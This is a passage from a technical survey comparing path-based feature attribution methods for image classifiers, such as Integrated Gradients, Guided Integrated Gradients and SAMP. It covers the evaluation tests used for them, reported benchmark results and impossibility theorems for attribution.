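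Someone who mainly wants to know whether the path matters can start with a test that needs less compute. The test divides a photograph into 64 patches and computes each patch's effect when it moves first and when it moves last. This takes 130 forward passes, all in parallel, and no gradients. A large difference between the two effects proves that the patch's attribution depends on the path. If the difference is small, the attribution may still depend on the path, as it did for the earlier function $a(b-c)$, and the remaining compute could then go to a search.

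## Do searched paths explain the model better?

A path search that takes ten times as long as the straight line should explain the model better. Nobody knows the true attributions for a trained image network, so researchers rely on substitute tests. Most change the image and measure how the output changes, some compare the attribution map with human annotations, and a few use models simple enough for the true attributions to be known.

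### Removing and restoring pixels

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the original pixels in order of attribution, highest first. After each step it records the network's score for the explained class. If the map ranks the important pixels highest, the score rises early, so a large area under the score curve is good. The deletion test removes pixels from the original in the same order, and a small area is good.

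In the running example, $f=2a+b+4ab$ at $(1,1)$, restoring $a$ first gives outputs of 0, 2 and 7, which average 3. Restoring $b$ first gives 0, 1 and 7, which average 2.67. For deletion, the average is 2.67 if $a$ is removed first and 3 if $b$ is, so a map that ranks $a$ above $b$ scores better on both tests. Integrated Gradients, with attributions of $(4,3)$, and Guided Integrated Gradients, with $(6,1)$, score the same because the tests use only the order of the attributions. Basic SAMP, with $(2,5)$, ranks $b$ first and does worse on both.

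Information curves are a variant of insertion that plots the network's performance against the amount of image information restored, instead of the number of pixels. The softmax information curve uses the class probability as the measure of performance, and the accuracy information curve uses the share of correct predictions. Magnitude Aligned Scoring, a newer variant, also measures whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in confidence.

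### The results that introduced the methods

Papers that propose a searched path usually report that it beats the straight line. The table gives some of these results for ImageNet.

| Method and network | Test | Searched method | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided, 40 anchors, Inception-v2 | softmax information curve (higher is better) | 0.551 | 0.499 |
| Boundary-based (BIG), ResNet-50 | share of attribution inside the object's box (higher) | 0.54 | 0.50 |
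| SAMP++, ResNet-50 | insertion (higher) | 1.116 | 0.725 |
| SAMP++, ResNet-50 | deletion (lower) | 0.145 | 0.197 |
| IG2, Inception-v3 | insertion (higher) | 0.656 | 0.476 |
| IG2, Inception-v3 | deletion (lower) | 0.115 | 0.205 |

AGI's first results were weaker. In Pan and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, its insertion score was only slightly above the plain gradient's, even with 20 false classes. When Wang and colleagues tested it on a standard ResNet-50 with 1,500 photographs, AGI placed 0.48 of its attribution inside the box, slightly less than Integrated Gradients. BIG did better than both, but SmoothGrad reached 0.55 without any search.

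IG2's gains come partly from its choice of reference images. Zhuo and Ge also tested Expected Gradients, which follows straight paths from the same kind of real images that IG2 uses as references. Its deletion score was 0.116 and IG2's was 0.115, so changing the reference images without any search can account for almost all of the improvement on that test. On insertion, Expected Gradients scored 0.557 and IG2 0.656, so the search can account for a substantial part of the improvement there. On short written questions the search hardly mattered, with insertion scores of 0.942 for IG2 and 0.937 for Integrated Gradients.

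SAMP's insertion score can exceed 1 because Zhang and colleagues divide the raw class score at each step by the raw score of the full image. Adding 10 to the raw scores of all classes changes no probability or prediction, but it would raise the ratio at a step from 5/10 (0.5) to 15/20 (0.75). The areas are therefore hard to compare between networks. They are also averages over only 100 photographs per dataset.

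### Guided Integrated Gradients five years later

Kapishnikov and colleagues reported in 2021 that their method, Guided Integrated Gradients, beat related methods in nearly every experiment. Myana and colleagues got a very different result in 2026 when they compared path methods on six ImageNet networks. Each cell below lists the figure for Integrated Gradients first and Guided Integrated Gradients second.

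| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Accuracy information curve (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.55 | 0.39 / 0.58 |
| EfficientNet | 0.36 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.17 / 0.36 | 0.60 / 0.58 | 0.47 / 0.56 |
| ViT-Base | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.79 |
| EVA-02 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.87 / 0.81 | 0.73 / 0.84 |
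| DeiT3 | 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.68 / 0.78 |

Guided Integrated Gradients is worse on deletion and on the accuracy information curve for all six networks. It has the worst deletion score of the six methods on every network except ViT-Base. Insertion results are mixed, and the guided path doubles the insertion score on MobileNetV4.

The two papers' results can both be right because they come from different measures. Kapishnikov and colleagues relied on overlap with human annotations and on the softmax information curve, so their better results need not hold for deletion. For the information curve, they averaged maps from a black and a white baseline, whereas Myana and colleagues used only a black one. The 2021 tests also used convolutional networks of that time, while three of the six networks in the 2026 comparison are transformers.

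The guided path's scores also depend on anchors, the points where it has to return to the straight line. Without them, its 2021 lead on the softmax information curve was only 0.550 to 0.544 on a ResNet. On Open Images, a second collection of photographs, the version without anchors lost by 0.634 to 0.694. Forty anchors raised its score to 0.734, but they also keep the path close to the straight line. If the 2026 test used no anchors, it tested the weakest version of the method. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of the 0.13 difference on ResNet-101.

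The greedy rule is another possible explanation. In the saturating model $\min(2a+b,\,1.5)$, Guided Integrated Gradients moves the weaker feature, $b$, first and gives attributions of $(0.5,1)$. Deleting $b$ first leaves the output at 1.5, because $a$ alone is enough to keep it there, so the deletion curve averages 1.0. The straight line ranks $a$ first and gets a better score of 0.83. If strong and weak pixels in a photograph can replace each other, moving the strong ones later lowers their attributions, and the resulting order scores worse on deletion. But in this example the order also scores worse on insertion, so the example can't explain the MobileNetV4 result.

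Other comparisons give mixed results. On a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues found that the guided path did better on deletion (0.167 against 0.197, where lower is better) but worse on insertion. On Inception-v3, Zhuo and Ge found that it did clearly better on insertion but slightly worse on deletion. In Myana and colleagues' own tests on photographs of cats and dogs, the guided path did better on deletion for three of five networks, including DINOv2 (0.377 against 0.464), but worse on a ResNet-50 (0.525 against 0.367).

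SmoothGrad's rank, like that of Guided Integrated Gradients, varies between studies. In Martino and Tschiatschek's results, SmoothGrad beats Integrated Gradients on both the insertion and deletion tests for a ResNet-18 and an Inception-v3. In Myana and colleagues' comparison, it loses on both tests for all six networks. A single table of insertion and deletion scores is therefore weak evidence that one path is better than another.

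The best results in the 2026 comparison came from methods that keep the straight-line path. ERIG and IDGI change only how each step's credit is divided, and one of them had the best deletion score on every network. ERIG's average lead over the strongest competitor was only 0.44 per cent. Neither method always improved on plain Integrated Gradients, which had the highest accuracy information score on ResNet-101.

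### Tests that resemble the method

Every removal test has a baseline of its own, because it must put something in place of a removed pixel. Suppose the model is linear, $f(x)=\sum_i w_ix_i$, and the test replaces feature $i$ with the value $r_i$. Removing that feature lowers the output by

$$w_i(x_i-r_i),$$

whatever has been removed before. The area under the deletion curve is smallest when the largest drops come first. But these drops are exactly the attributions of Integrated Gradients with baseline $r$, so no method can do better than the straight line from the test's own replacement image. Insertion from the same image gives the same result.

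An adversarial baseline can therefore do worse on such a test without being wrong. Suppose $f=3a+b$, the input is $(0.5,2)$, and the decision boundary is at $f=0$. A zero baseline gives attributions of 1.5 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so $b$ ranks first. BIG gives 3.15 and 0.35, so $a$ ranks first. If the deletion test sets features to zero, the zero baseline's ranking does better, because removing $b$ lowers the output by 2 and removing $a$ lowers it by 1.5. If the test instead lowers a feature by 0.1, BIG's ranking does better, because the output falls by 0.3 for $a$ and 0.1 for $b$. Adversarial baselines favour features whose small changes lower the score, so a test that makes such changes uses the same criterion as the attack.

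With SAMP the resemblance is closer. Its forward search restores at each step the pixels that promise the largest rise in the score, which is almost a description of how to do well at insertion. Its backward search does the same for deletion. Zhang and colleagues ran the two directions separately:

| Search used by SAMP | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| image to baseline | 0.108 | 0.659 |
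| baseline to image | 0.199 | 1.330 |
| both | 0.159 | 1.056 |
| Integrated Gradients, for comparison | 0.197 | 0.725 |

Each search direction does extremely well on the test it imitates but no better than the straight line on the other. If either search had found the pixels the network depends on, it would probably beat the straight line on both tests. Zhang and colleagues sum the two maps as a compromise, and the sum beats Integrated Gradients on both tests.

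The search's baselines matter in the same way. The deletion test fills in black and the insertion test fills in a blurred image, and SAMP scored best when its two searches used the same pair. Replacing the blurred image with black in the forward search cut the insertion score from 1.130 to 0.779, not far above the straight line's 0.725. Zhang and colleagues point out the match between baselines and tests, and concede that such tests may leak information.

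Shorter steps, which bring SAMP closer to a true path integral, made its deletion score worse. As the limit on each step shrank from a tenth of the image's total brightness to a two-hundredth, the score rose from 0.159 to 0.279. At a fiftieth, it was 0.218, worse than Integrated Gradients. Part of SAMP's lead on deletion therefore depends on coarse steps. The lead nearly vanished on μFidelity, a test less like SAMP's own search. μFidelity removes random groups of pixels and measures how well their summed attributions correlate with the fall in the model's score. On handwritten digits, SAMP++ scored 0.461, while Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients both scored 0.453.

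Resemblance of this kind is common. Martino and Tschiatschek fill in removed pixels with blurred ones, and of the ten outside methods in their comparison, Blur Integrated Gradients did best on insertion and deletion. They suspect that its path of blurred images suits the test. Their own FRInGe had the highest insertion score under Magnitude Aligned Scoring on five of six networks. On the ordinary tests it beat Integrated Gradients but not always SmoothGrad:

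| Method | ResNet-18, insertion | ResNet-18, deletion | Inception-v3, insertion | Inception-v3, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.415 | 0.178 | 0.647 | 0.271 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.477 | 0.122 | 0.690 | 0.206 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.563 | 0.096 | 0.758 | 0.174 |
| FRInGe | 0.492 | 0.130 | 0.709 | 0.240 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.541 | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.208 |

Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe's settings for each network to maximise a combination of insertion, deletion and infidelity (a measure of how well attributions predict the effect of changing the input). The ordinary scores therefore partly reflect this tuning. They did not tune directly for the magnitude-aligned scores, although those scores use the same blurred replacements.

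SIGMA scales each gradient map to match the loss of confidence at that step, and the softmax information curve measures how quickly confidence returns as pixels are restored. For a photograph of a ladybird, Henry and colleagues report an area under this curve of 0.93 for SIGMA's complete map and 0.42 for pixels restored in random order. Gradients from the part of the path where confidence changed quickly scored 0.92 alone, and those from the flat part scored 0.69. The flat part therefore contains usable information, since it scored above the random order, but adding it improved the final map by only 0.01. On a photograph of a Dobermann, SIGMA also scored higher than Integrated Gradients, Guided Integrated Gradients and IG2. These examples each use a single photograph, and the weighting by confidence gives SIGMA an advantage on this test.

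Kapishnikov and colleagues devised a test that removes no pixels. They integrate along a closed route, from an image through two random points and back to the image. They argue that every pixel's correct attribution is zero, because each route has a reverse route with opposite attributions, so the average over all routes is zero. On 10,000 routes, the squared error of Integrated Gradients was 3.6 to 5.2 times that of Guided Integrated Gradients, depending on the network. But a method that gave every pixel zero would get a perfect score on this test. Guided Integrated Gradients is designed to keep the total absolute attribution low, which lowers the error whether or not the remaining attribution goes to the right pixels.

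### Overlap with objects

Many papers compare the map with a region that people have marked as the object. This avoids strange, half-deleted images, but it tests whether the map agrees with people. A network might recognise boats mainly by the water around them. A map that correctly highlighted the water would then score worse than one that wrongly highlighted the boat, even though only the first would show a developer the network's fault.

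A method can get a good overlap score without using the network at all. As a control, Kapishnikov and colleagues included an edge detector that computes how much each pixel differs from its eight neighbours. It scored 0.606 on Open Images, higher than Integrated Gradients, and 0.643 on retinal scans, higher than Guided Integrated Gradients without anchors. Objects tend to have more edges than backgrounds, so picking out edges raises a method's overlap score.

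The annotations are also flawed. Wang and colleagues found that many boxes missed relevant objects or were too large to isolate the relevant features. They still preferred boxes because they wanted to know whether the network associates the right features with the label. That is a reasonable question about the network, but answering it tests the explanation only if we assume that the network uses the object. For photographs of faces, Zhuo and Ge had no human annotations and used regions generated by another neural network.

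The choice of overlap measure can also reverse a result. Kapishnikov and colleagues' measure depends only on the ranking of the pixels, and on it Guided Integrated Gradients beat the straight line for ordinary photographs. Myana and colleagues rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, keep the pixels above a series of thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and divide the area these pixels share with the object by their combined area. On this measure, the guided path lost to the straight line on all six networks, for example by 0.045 to 0.078 on ResNet-101.

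A few extreme pixels can distort the second measure. If one pixel's attribution is a hundred times larger than the next, the rest of the map falls below the lowest threshold, and the overlap is close to zero even when every highly ranked pixel lies on the object. IDGI ranked pixels well enough to get the best insertion score on ResNet-101, but the sizes of its attributions gave it the lowest overlap on all six networks.

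### Models with known answers

A synthetic model can avoid both problems, because its designer knows how the output depends on the features. Zhuo and Ge used XAI-BENCH, a collection of synthetic tests, to compare explanations of a small network trained on artificial data, for which the true Shapley values can be computed. The table shows how strongly each method's attributions correlate with those values, as well as each method's infidelity (lower is better).

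| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| random attributions | −0.060 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.714 | 0.015 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.681 | 0.021 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.814 | 0.014 |
| IG2 | 0.833 | 0.021 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.901 | 0.015 |

Searching only for the path made both figures worse. IG2 improved the correlation, but Expected Gradients, which uses real data as baselines without a search, achieves most of the same improvement over Integrated Gradients. KernelSHAP's top score is unsurprising, since it estimates Shapley values. Even here, the "true" answer depends on a convention for how to divide interaction effects among features. On monotonicity, another test in the collection, random attributions scored higher than Integrated Gradients (0.458 to 0.440), so a known data source does not guarantee a useful measure.

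Myana and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with Guided Integrated Gradients on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds built from removable parts such as beaks and wings. Removing one part at a time shows how much the network relies on it. One of the tests measures how well the order of the attributions matches the order of these effects. For a ResNet-50, the average rank correlation was 0.18 for Integrated Gradients and −0.13 for Guided Integrated Gradients. For VGG16, it was 0.34 and 0.18. The guided path was slightly ahead only for a vision transformer, at 0.33 against 0.30. Across all tests and networks, it was behind in 20 of 21 comparisons.

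This is stronger evidence than another deletion curve on photographs, because a bird without a beak is still a clean image, and the parts are the same for every method. However, the individual scores for Integrated Gradients all have a zero in the third decimal place, unlike those for the other methods, so they may come from a separate run with different settings.

*XAI-Units* (2025) breaks the problem down further, with small models that each isolate one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction, a cancellation or a jump in the output. For interactions, the designer of such a test has to decide what the right answer is. Suppose a switch $s$, either 0 or 1, sets the weight of a feature $a$:

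$$f(a,s)=a(1+2s),$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. With the switch on, $a$ has a weight of 3. A designer who regards the switch as mere context would expect attributions of 3 for $a$ and 0 for $s$.

Integrated Gradients gives $(2,1)$ and fails. Guided Integrated Gradients starts where the partial derivatives are 1 for $a$ and 0 for $s$, so it moves the switch first and gives exactly the expected $(3,0)$. Basic SAMP moves $a$ first and gives $(1,2)$, which is further from the expected answer than the straight line's result. But a designer who wanted to know what turning on the switch added once $a$ was in place would expect $(1,2)$, and SAMP would pass. A test with a known model can show that a method credits a feature the model ignores or that its attributions have the wrong sum. When a feature interacts with others, whether a path passes the test depends on the order the designer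 had in mind.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on what attributions can reveal about a model. Suppose a user wants to know whether a small increase in one feature would raise the score, and bases the answer on the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability of answering no when it is no. For any complete and linear attribution method, and any sufficiently rich class of models, the guaranteed performance satisfies

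$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1 .$$

Random guessing already achieves a sum of 1. The result covers Integrated Gradients and Shapley values, and neural networks are easily rich enough for it to apply. Bilodeau and colleagues extend it to practical tasks such as detecting reliance on a spurious feature and advising an applicant on what to change.

Two functions of one feature are enough to see why:

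$$f_1(a)=a,\qquad f_2(a)=3a-2a^2,$$

with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both rise from 0 to 1, so completeness gives $a$ an attribution of 1 in each case. At the input, however, the slope of $f_1$ is 1 and that of $f_2$ is $-1$, so raising $a$ further helps in the first model and hurts in the second. A rule based on the attribution must treat the two alike. If it answers "helps" with probability $p$, it is right with probability $p$ for $f_1$ and $1-p$ for $f_2$, and these always add up to 1.

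Methods that use the model to search for a path are generally not linear in the model, so the theorem as stated does not cover Guided Integrated Gradients, SAMP or Geodesic Integrated Gradients. The example still applies to them. Adding the same function of a second feature to both models keeps each one a sum of one-feature functions. For such sums, every path between the same endpoints gives the same attributions, so no choice of path can distinguish $f_1$ from $f_2$.

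Suppose instead that we search for the baseline, and that the decision boundary lies at a score of 0.9. The nearest boundary point is $a=0.9$ for $f_1$ and about $a=1.085$ for $f_2$, on the other side of the input. The credit is 0.1 in both cases, because completeness requires it to equal the score minus 0.9. The attribution again doesn't answer this question, but the baseline does. The first applicant should avoid a decrease in $a$, and the second an increase. A user of BIG who looks only at the heat map misses this information.

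The theorems describe the worst case over many possible models. They rule out a guarantee that an attribution describes the model's behaviour near the input. Attributions from a particular trained network can still be better than chance, and the insertion scores reported earlier are well above those of a random order. The attribution of 1 is also still correct, since $a$ did account for the whole change from the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model on it directly. A single extra evaluation at $a=1.01$ distinguishes the two functions, since $f_1$ outputs 1.01 and $f_2$ outputs about 0.99.
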